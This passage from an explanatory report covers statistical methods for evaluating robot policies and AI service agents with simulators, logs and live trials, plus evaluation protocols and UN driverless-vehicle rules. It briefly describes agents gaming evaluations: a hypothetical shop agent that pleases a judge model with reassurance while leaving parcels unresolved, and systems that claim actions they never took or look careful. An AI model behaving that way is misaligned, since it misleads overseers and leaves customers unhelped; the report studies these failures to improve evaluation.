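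The simulator also has to stay fixed. If developers adjust it until it reproduces the 50 real results, the measured difference will be close to zero even if the simulator is still wrong elsewhere. They need separate real trials for tuning, and those add to the number of real trials the test requires, just as hidden online tuning adds to the number an offline method requires.

A correction measured on one policy may be wrong for another. Some world models overestimate weak policies most, so applying a weak policy's correction to a stronger one could make the stronger policy look worse than it is.

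### Giving the simulator less weight

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid most of the loss from a poor simulator by multiplying its results by a weight β:

(1/N) Σⱼ β f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ [y(xᵢ) − β f(xᵢ)].

A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight and the resulting variance are

β = [N/(N + n)] × Cov(y, f)/Var(f),

Var(estimate) = [Var(y)/n] × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)],

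where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results in matched trials. In the example with 30% disagreement, both robots succeed in 47.5% of scenes. If their results were unrelated, that figure would be 0.60 × 0.65, or 39%. The covariance is the difference, 0.085, so the best weight is about 0.36 and the standard error falls from 0.078 to 0.065.

| Disagreement in matched trials | Correlation ρ | Real trials only | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
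|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.68 | 0.069 | 0.055 | 0.051 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| 47% (results unrelated) | 0 | 0.069 | 0.097 | 0.069 |

The last column assumes that the tester knows the best weight. In practice, the tester has to estimate it, which causes some error when there are few matched trials. Using the same trials to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also adds a small bias.

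Luo and colleagues also train a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the scene. This can raise the correlation, but trials used for training can't also be used in the estimate. If the tester in the 30% example trained the model on half of the 50 matched trials, the correlation would have to rise from 0.36 to about 0.76 for the estimate to be no worse than before. The paper's condition for a net gain leaves out this loss of trials, so it is too easy to meet. The tester can avoid the loss by training the model on paired data from related projects.

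In driving tests, the method reduced the variance by up to 82.9%, equivalent to running nearly six times as many of the harder-to-run trials. One experiment used open-loop scores as the easier measurement and closed-loop scores as the harder one. An offline score can therefore help estimate closed-loop performance even if it would be misleading on its own.

### Savings on real robots

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied PPI to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. They tested how well one policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled the other objects.

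Results for each matched object were averaged over five starting positions on the real robot and 100 in simulation. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, and the real and simulated averages had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 matched objects and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get the same width without simulation. For a more general policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer.

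When the group removed the hardest starting position from the tests of the general policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator no longer helped. Whether a simulator gives a useful correction can therefore depend on the test conditions, even when the policy, robot and simulator stay the same.

The estimate assumed that the extra simulated objects were comparable to the matched ones, which was only approximately true. The extra objects came from public collections of 3D models, while the matched ones came from the laboratory. The group removed unsuitable objects, but if the rest were easier or harder to pick up than the laboratory's, the estimate would be off by that difference.

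The way a tester calculates the confidence interval also matters when there are few real trials, because the usual formulas assume a large sample or a well-estimated variance. Badithela and colleagues used a method that guarantees coverage for any number of trials. In their experiments, intervals based on a tuned weight could miss the true value more often than the confidence level allows, and adding simulations could make this worse.

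### Confidence intervals when the real data are old logs

Sometimes even a few live trials of a new policy are unsafe. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) combines logs from an older policy with synthetic rollouts from a model of the environment, and provides two kinds of confidence interval.

One estimator is for the policy's average return over all starting situations. It starts with the average return of the synthetic rollouts, then corrects it using importance-weighted returns from the logs.

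The other interval is for a particular starting situation, such as a patient at a certain stage of a disease:

1. Split the logs in half and train a generative model on one half.
2. Generate synthetic rollouts that begin in the same situations as the logged ones.
3. On the other half, calculate the differences between logged and synthetic returns, and weight them for the change of policy.
4. Find a range that contains, for example, the middle 90% of the weighted differences.
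5. Add this range to the average synthetic return for the situation of interest.

Mandyam and colleagues tested the methods on simulated inventory control, robot control and sepsis treatment, and on hospital records. The intervals had the intended coverage and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone. However, synthetic rollouts don't remove the coverage problems of ordinary off-policy evaluation.

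The range in step 4 also describes individual differences, so it can be a poor guide to the average difference. Suppose 2% of patients do far worse than the synthetic rollouts predict and the rest do exactly as predicted. The middle 90% of differences would all be zero, but the average difference could be large.

### Collecting logs for a later evaluation

A developer who knows that an evaluation is coming can collect more useful logs for it. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which logging policy gives the smallest error under importance weighting. If nothing is known about the target policy or the rewards, choosing actions uniformly at random gives the best protection against the worst case. If both are known and each reward is 0 or 1, the best probability of an action is proportional to

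π(a|s) × √μ(s, a),

where π is the target policy and μ is the action's chance of success. An action gets more trials if the target policy takes it often or if it succeeds often.

In the earlier example, article A has a click rate of 5% and article B has 10%. The target policy shows A to 20% of visitors and B to 80%, and the formula gives optimal logging probabilities of about 15% and 85%. With 1,000 visitors, the estimated click rate has a standard error of 0.90 percentage points under these probabilities, compared with 1.77 if the site logs with the old shares of 80% and 20%. The old policy would need almost four times as many visitors to reach the same precision. Logging with the optimal probabilities is also slightly more precise than running the target policy itself, and it yields a few more clicks.

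The gain can be much larger when there are many actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a choice among 10,000 items with a target policy that used only the best ten. A logging policy that concentrated on ten items with high predicted rewards needed 1,000 records to match the accuracy of 100,000 records from uniform logging. But the estimate will be biased if the predictions leave out an item that the target policy would show.

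The group therefore suggests policies that favor promising actions without choosing the same one every time. It also recommends moving uncertain reward predictions toward their average before using them. If the developer plans to compare several policies, the logs should cover the actions any of them might take.

### Testing the policies that are hard to rank

Running the same number of trials on every robot policy wastes trials on differences that are already clear. The AnyRank method of Badithela and colleagues shifts trials toward unresolved comparisons. The tester sets a maximum chance of any ranking error, such as 10%, and the method divides it among all pairs of policies. With three policies, each of the three pairs might start with 3.3%. When the results settle one pair, its share is split between the other two, which then have 5% each. The last unsettled pair gets the full 10%, so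 settling it takes less evidence than it would have at the start.

Each new trial usually goes to a policy in an unresolved pair that has a large share of the budget. Simulated results can set the initial shares, giving more to pairs that look easy to separate. Settling those pairs first releases their budget for the harder ones. A bad simulator may slow the method, but the error limit still holds as long as the tester fixes the initial shares before the real trials begin.

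AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer real trials than a method that divides the error budget equally and never reallocates it. Little of this reduction came from good simulation. In a towel-folding test, using predictions from a world model that had a correlation of 0.89 with reality reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

Some differences between policies are too small to settle even with thousands of trials. After 5,106 trials of the seven RoboArena policies, AnyRank could identify the two weakest but couldn't order the other five. The leaderboard's usual method, which fits scores to people's preferences, ranked all seven but with no guarantee that the ranking was right. On a smaller set of trials, that method had ranked one policy above another that later proved better.

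A tester can also choose the conditions in which to try a single policy. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this for camera angle, table height and object position, with a limit of 100 real trials. Conditions chosen this way are not a random sample, so to use them for PPI, the tester has to record the selection probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

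### Stopping early without inflating the error rate

Checking the results after each trial and stopping when the difference becomes significant raises the false positive rate, because each check is another chance for random variation to look like an improvement. If there is no real difference, an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated at five evenly spaced points, will still find one about 14% of the time.

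Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a test that stays valid whenever the tester stops. It works like a series of bets that a new policy is better than an old one:

1. Start with an evidence score of X = 1.
2. Try both policies and score their results, r_new and r_old, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply X by 1 + ξ(r_new − r_old), where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen using only earlier trials.
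4. Stop and declare the new policy better if X reaches 1/α, or 20 for an error rate of 5%.

With a stake of 0.5, X grows by half when only the new policy succeeds and halves when only the old one does. It stays the same if both succeed or both fail. Eight wins with no losses raise X to 25.6, which is above the stopping threshold of 20. If the new policy is no better, X is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however often the tester checks.

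Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed for a decision, because two failed attempts may differ in how much of the task they completed. In five real-robot comparisons with a combined maximum of 500 trials, the new test needed 388 trials with success-or-failure scores and 286 with partial credit. One comparison remained undecided in both cases. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a method designed for success-or-failure results, which needed 376 trials. An older general method needed 260 with partial credit, so the new test isn't always the fastest.

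With partial credit, however, a policy that usually completes most of a task may have a higher average score than one that finishes it more often. A factory that benefits only from finished work should compare success rates, even if this takes more trials.

A test that can stop early tends to stop when the observed difference is unusually large, so an ordinary confidence interval calculated then can be misleading. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends reporting a confidence sequence instead, which is a series of intervals that together remain valid whenever the test stops. For tests without early stopping, it recommends about 100 real trials to estimate one success rate to within about ten percentage points.

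### When no correction helps

Live trials can't correct for a failure that never occurs in them. Suppose a robot drops wet glasses, which make up 1% of the objects it will handle, and the simulator doesn't model water. A random sample of 50 live trials has a 61% chance of including no wet glass. If all the simulated and real trials succeed, every matched difference is zero. The usual formula then gives an estimated success rate of 100% with a standard error of zero, although the true rate is 99%.

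With no failures in 50 live trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still about 5.8%, and more simulated successes can't lower it without further assumptions. Gao and colleagues similarly note that 20 successes in 20 trials are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. A tester needs about 300 random trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

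A tester who suspects that wet glasses are a problem can test them more often and then reduce their weight in the estimate, as with risky conversations in replay tests. But the tester must know what to test and how often it occurs, and the simulator in this example can't provide either.

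## What should an evaluation protocol for a mixed system require?

A mixed system needs several kinds of test, because logs, simulators and live trials miss different failures. A protocol specifies in advance what the tester wants to know, which test can measure it, and which result would stop a release. Without one, a developer has to decide which scores matter after seeing them, as OpenAI did when experts' doubts about GPT-4o conflicted with good test results.

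### The steps, in order

1. Name the quantity to be estimated. This means stating which version is under test, which users or situations count, how long the outcome takes to appear, and whether the system keeps learning. Two tests that differ on any of these can disagree even if both are accurate.
2. Give each component a test that can reveal its failures. A log of old questions can show that a search tool finds the wrong page, but not that a customer will give up after the third question.
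3. Record the probability of every logged action, along with its source: which version acted, whether the user was real or simulated, and whether the record went into training. The probabilities make importance weighting possible later, and the source labels keep training cases out of the test.
4. Check the offline score against live results for earlier versions. A score that has predicted well for one kind of change may fail for another.
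5. Write down a forecast and a release rule, then freeze both, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.
6. Run the cheap tests first, and use them to reject only candidates that are clearly worse.
7. Test the remaining candidates live alongside the current version, on randomly assigned users. Holidays, price changes and software faults then affect all the versions alike.
8. Compare the forecast with what happened, and keep the failed forecasts. They are the evidence for step 4 next time.

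### A shop's agent and two candidates

Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles late and missing parcels. A search tool finds the relevant policy, a language model talks to the customer, and an offer rule decides whether to offer a voucher. The shop trained the first two on old conversations, while the offer rule learns from customers' responses. The shop currently uses version A and is considering replacing it with B or C.

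The shop wants to know what share of customers with a parcel problem would need no further contact within seven days. It freezes the offer rule so that each version stays the same throughout the test. It also sets a separate limit on harm by requiring that a new version pay no more wrong refunds than A.

The search tool is the easiest part to test, since 500 old questions with known answers are enough. The offer rule makes one random choice per conversation, so the shop can evaluate it from logs. In one week, the rule gave each of 10,000 customers a 10% chance of a voucher. Of the 1,000 who got one, 78% needed no further contact, compared with 66% of the rest. Offering vouchers to half of all customers should raise the share who need no further contact from 67% to about 72%, which the shop can weigh against the cost of the vouchers. This estimate holds only for version A, because version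 B may word the offer differently.

The language model needs tests of whole conversations as well as single replies:

| Test | A | B | C | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix replay: acceptable next replies, according to a judge model | 82% | 88% | 84% | Reject broken candidates |
| Simulation: customers who left satisfied | 71% | 74% | 75% | Choose candidates for the live test |
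| Live use: customers with no further contact in seven days | 68% | 64% | 71% | Release or reject |

The decisions in the last column depend on how often each test correctly predicted the direction of the live change in ten earlier releases. The replay score was right in six, and coin flips would do at least that well 38% of the time. The simulator was right in nine, where the chance is only 1%.

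Before the live test, the shop forecasts each candidate's live rate by adding its simulated gain to A's usual live rate of 68%. It fixes these forecasts at 71% for B and 72% for C. It then assigns 3,000 customers to each version, rather than assigning individual conversations, because someone who came back within seven days might otherwise get two versions.

B does 4 points worse than A (95% interval 1.6 to 6.4), so the shop rejects it. B had learned to reassure customers and ask them to wait. The judge scored the reassurance highly, and the simulated customers left satisfied, but the simulation ended when the conversation did. Many real customers wrote again two days later because they still had no parcel.

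C does better than A by 3 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.3. Both systems paid six wrong refunds, too few to rule out that C's true rate of wrong refunds is twice A's. The shop therefore releases C to a quarter of its customers first and keeps counting wrong refunds.

The frozen forecasts were wrong by 7 points for B and 1 point for C, an average of 4. Assuming no change from A would have given an average error of 3.5 points. The simulator still predicts the direction of a change well, with ten of 12 correct, but the shop shouldn't use it to predict the size. The shop should also add simulated customers who come back if their parcel doesn't arrive.

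### Why the scores should stay separate

Averaging the three scores gives 73.7 for A, 75.3 for B and 76.7 for C. B ranks above A because it scores higher in replay and simulation, even though it does worse with real customers. The average doesn't estimate anything the shop wants to know, since it combines single replies, simulated satisfaction and seven-day outcomes with arbitrary weights.

Reporting results separately keeps such conflicts visible but doesn't settle them. Successive gates settle them by requiring a candidate to pass each test before it reaches the next. They also protect users from the worst candidates, but they can reject good ones. If each of three gates independently rejects 10% of good candidates by mistake, about 27% of good candidates never reach release. The developer won't notice, because rejected candidates have no live results. The developer could measure this loss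 by running a small live test on a few randomly chosen candidates that were rejected for low scores, excluding any rejected for dangerous behavior.

A statistical correction can properly combine two scores if the trials are matched. Suppose C succeeds on 75% of 1,000 simulated tasks, and the shop then recruits 100 people to carry out other tasks that simulated customers also perform. C succeeds with 70 of the people and 76 of their simulated counterparts, so the correction used for robot trials subtracts the 6-point difference from 75%, giving 69%. If the matched results disagree on 12 of the 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.7 points, compared with 4.6 for the recruited people alone. But recruits aren't waiting for a real parcel, so this estimate can help choose candidates for the live test but can't replace it.

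A protocol can use all three methods by reporting every score separately, making decisions through gates, and applying a correction within a gate where matched trials exist.

### A food-delivery agent in practice

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent for a food-delivery platform in seven regions that follows many of these steps. The agent first learned from logs of an older agent based on GPT-5.4. It then served some customers, and the developers retrained it on its own confirmed failures. Before retraining, they tried to establish whether the model, the written service rules, a tool or the judge caused each failure. Where they could, they reran the case, changing one of these at a time.

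Each new version of the agent is first tested on 559 simulated cases, which a program builds from the current service rules and then freezes. In one kind of case, the system lists an order as delivered but the customer never received it. The agent can learn the order's status only by looking it up, and the simulated customer can dispute the delivery only after hearing about it. A separate program tracks the order and changes it only when the agent takes an action, not when the agent merely claims to have issued a refund. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, do nothing prohibited and leave the order in the right state.

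An outside model then checks the same conversations for errors that the pass mark misses, without being told which version produced them. The developers average the share of cases passed and the share free of confirmed errors, and the result must be at least as high as the deployed version's. A live comparison with GPT-5.4 follows, and a person approves the release. The last column of the table shows the new agent's share of four- and five-star ratings minus GPT-5.4's over the same period, in percentage points.

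| Version | Confirmed errors | Simulated cases passed | Average score | Live difference from GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.60% | 96.80% | 96.10 | – |
| V0 | 6.42% | 93.00% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 4.35% | 93.12% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 4.72% | 94.58% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 4.47% | 95.30% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 4.11% | 95.17% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 1.97% | 94.10% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

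V1 improved on V0 on both offline measures, but its live deficit was 3.45 points larger. This may be chance, since the p-value for V0's deficit implies a standard error of about 2.1 points for that figure alone. Across the six versions, the average score and the live difference have a rank correlation of 0.83. But the average rose with every version, so ranking the versions by release date gives the same correlation.

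The average also obscures the trade-off between passing more cases and making fewer errors. V5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average score, although V5's pass rate is 2.7 points lower and its confirmed-error rate is 2.6 points lower. A company most worried about unresolved complaints might prefer GPT-5.4, and one most worried about false promises might prefer V5. Jiang and colleagues average the two measures so that a large gain on one can make up for a small loss on the other. The average did help identify a flawed experimental version that immediately handed customers to a human. It had confirmed errors in only 1.88% of cases but passed only 15.1%, so a minimum pass rate would also have caught it.

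Jiang and colleagues conclude that V5 matches GPT-5.4 in customer satisfaction, but the p-value of 0.47 implies a 95% interval from about −3 to +6 points, so V5 could still be slightly worse. The release rule sets a numerical threshold for the offline average but none for the live comparison. V1, V2 and V3 all trailed GPT-5.4, yet each became the starting point for the next version. The developers have not yet measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones, which is part of step 4.

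### The UN's rules for automated vehicles

A failed live trial of a driverless car can kill someone, so regulators want much more evidence before the car reaches the road. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted rules for fully self-driving vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main requirements. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. They must also monitor the vehicles in use and fit them with data recorders. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human.

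The manufacturer combines this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the March draft, authorities would judge whether the simulation evidence is credible and could demand audits, demonstrations or more tests. An amendment proposed in June, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulator.

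The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense because traffic varies endlessly and a manufacturer could tune a car to any fixed list of tests. But it also leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment, so two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a guidance document, still in draft, meant to make their interpretations more consistent.

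The new framework has two legal instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and a UN Regulation under which authorities approve vehicles. The UN Regulation was still not in force in early December 2026, although UN News had expected the framework to take effect in about a month. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The legal text is in document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from March 24, 2026.

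### The argument for a design science

The UN drafts ask manufacturers to justify their test methods. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, ask the same of researchers who build interactive benchmarks. They describe an evaluation as a function

E: X → Y,

where X is the evidence a tester accepts and Y is the set of possible judgments. In an ordinary benchmark, X contains final answers. In an interactive one, it contains records of whole runs in which the system's earlier actions affected what it met later. A conversation with scripted user messages doesn't qualify, however long it is.

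The group found that many benchmarks record whole runs but then score only whether the system succeeded. It wants designers to specify the complete system under test, including its tools and memory, as well as the starting conditions, the behavior of users, and the rules for stopping and resetting. They should also test recovery from errors, and report outcomes, process and risk separately. The paper answers six objections:

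| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Live and executable benchmarks already do this | A benchmark can use fresh questions or run code and still judge only the final answer |
| It costs too much and favors large laboratories | Use it only where the claim depends on interaction; many tests already record useful steps and then ignore them |
| Scoring final answers is enough for most purposes | It often is, but a system can reach the right result by damaging data or ignoring a user's limits |
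| Only task success is objective | Scoring success alone assumes that all successful runs are equally good |
| Systems will learn to look careful | Cause a real failure and see whether the system repairs it |
| It mixes the model with the engineering around it | People use the whole system; to compare models, keep the rest the same |

The reply about task success is convincing, and the food-delivery example supports it: the agent that handed everyone to a human looked excellent when judged only on errors. But separate scores don't show how much extra risk a higher success rate is worth, so someone still has to set a release rule. The reply about cost is weaker. Using steps that a test already records makes scoring cheaper, but it doesn't remove the cost of the long runs. The paper also has no experiment showing that benchmarks built this way predict live performance better.

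### Realism, live users and access to logs

Xuan and colleagues see no single best balance between realism and control. A realistic test is noisy and hard to repeat, while a controlled simulator may give high scores to tricks that work only in that simulator. A protocol for a mixed system can use both realism and control. The food-delivery test fixes the starting conditions and lets the conversation develop, and the live comparison runs both agents over the same period. Developers can't repeat that period later, but the comparison was fair when they made it. A frozen test also goes out of date when the service rules change. The developers then build a new test and have to rerun the old version of the agent on it before they can compare scores.

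Live trials also expose people to versions that may be worse. In the shop example, testing B left about 120 more customers with an unresolved problem than A would have. If the shop had released B to 50,000 customers a month because of its offline scores, it would have left about 2,000 more with an unresolved problem every month. A small trial is therefore easy to defend when the harm is minor and reversible, customers can reach a person, and the shop will stop early if B does badly.

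The food-delivery agent is a harder case. For five weeks, some customers dealt with versions that scored three to eight points below GPT-5.4, and the failures they experienced became training data. Jiang and colleagues require authorization to collect conversations, removal of identifying details, and human approval of each release, but these safeguards don't settle whether customers should know they are part of a trial.

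Outsiders can rarely check any of this because logs contain personal and commercial information, and public conversations are only a partial substitute. Independent researchers don't get the access that the UN rules give regulators. Those rules allow audits and require manufacturers to report serious incidents, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes.

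Even without a regulator to satisfy, a developer could publish its frozen forecasts and the counts behind each score, and let an auditor run new tests inside its systems. Publishing the forecasts would make it harder to report only the successes. The auditor would also need to see a sample of the original conversations, because the forecasts wouldn't reveal an incomplete log or a kind of failure that a judge model had missed.
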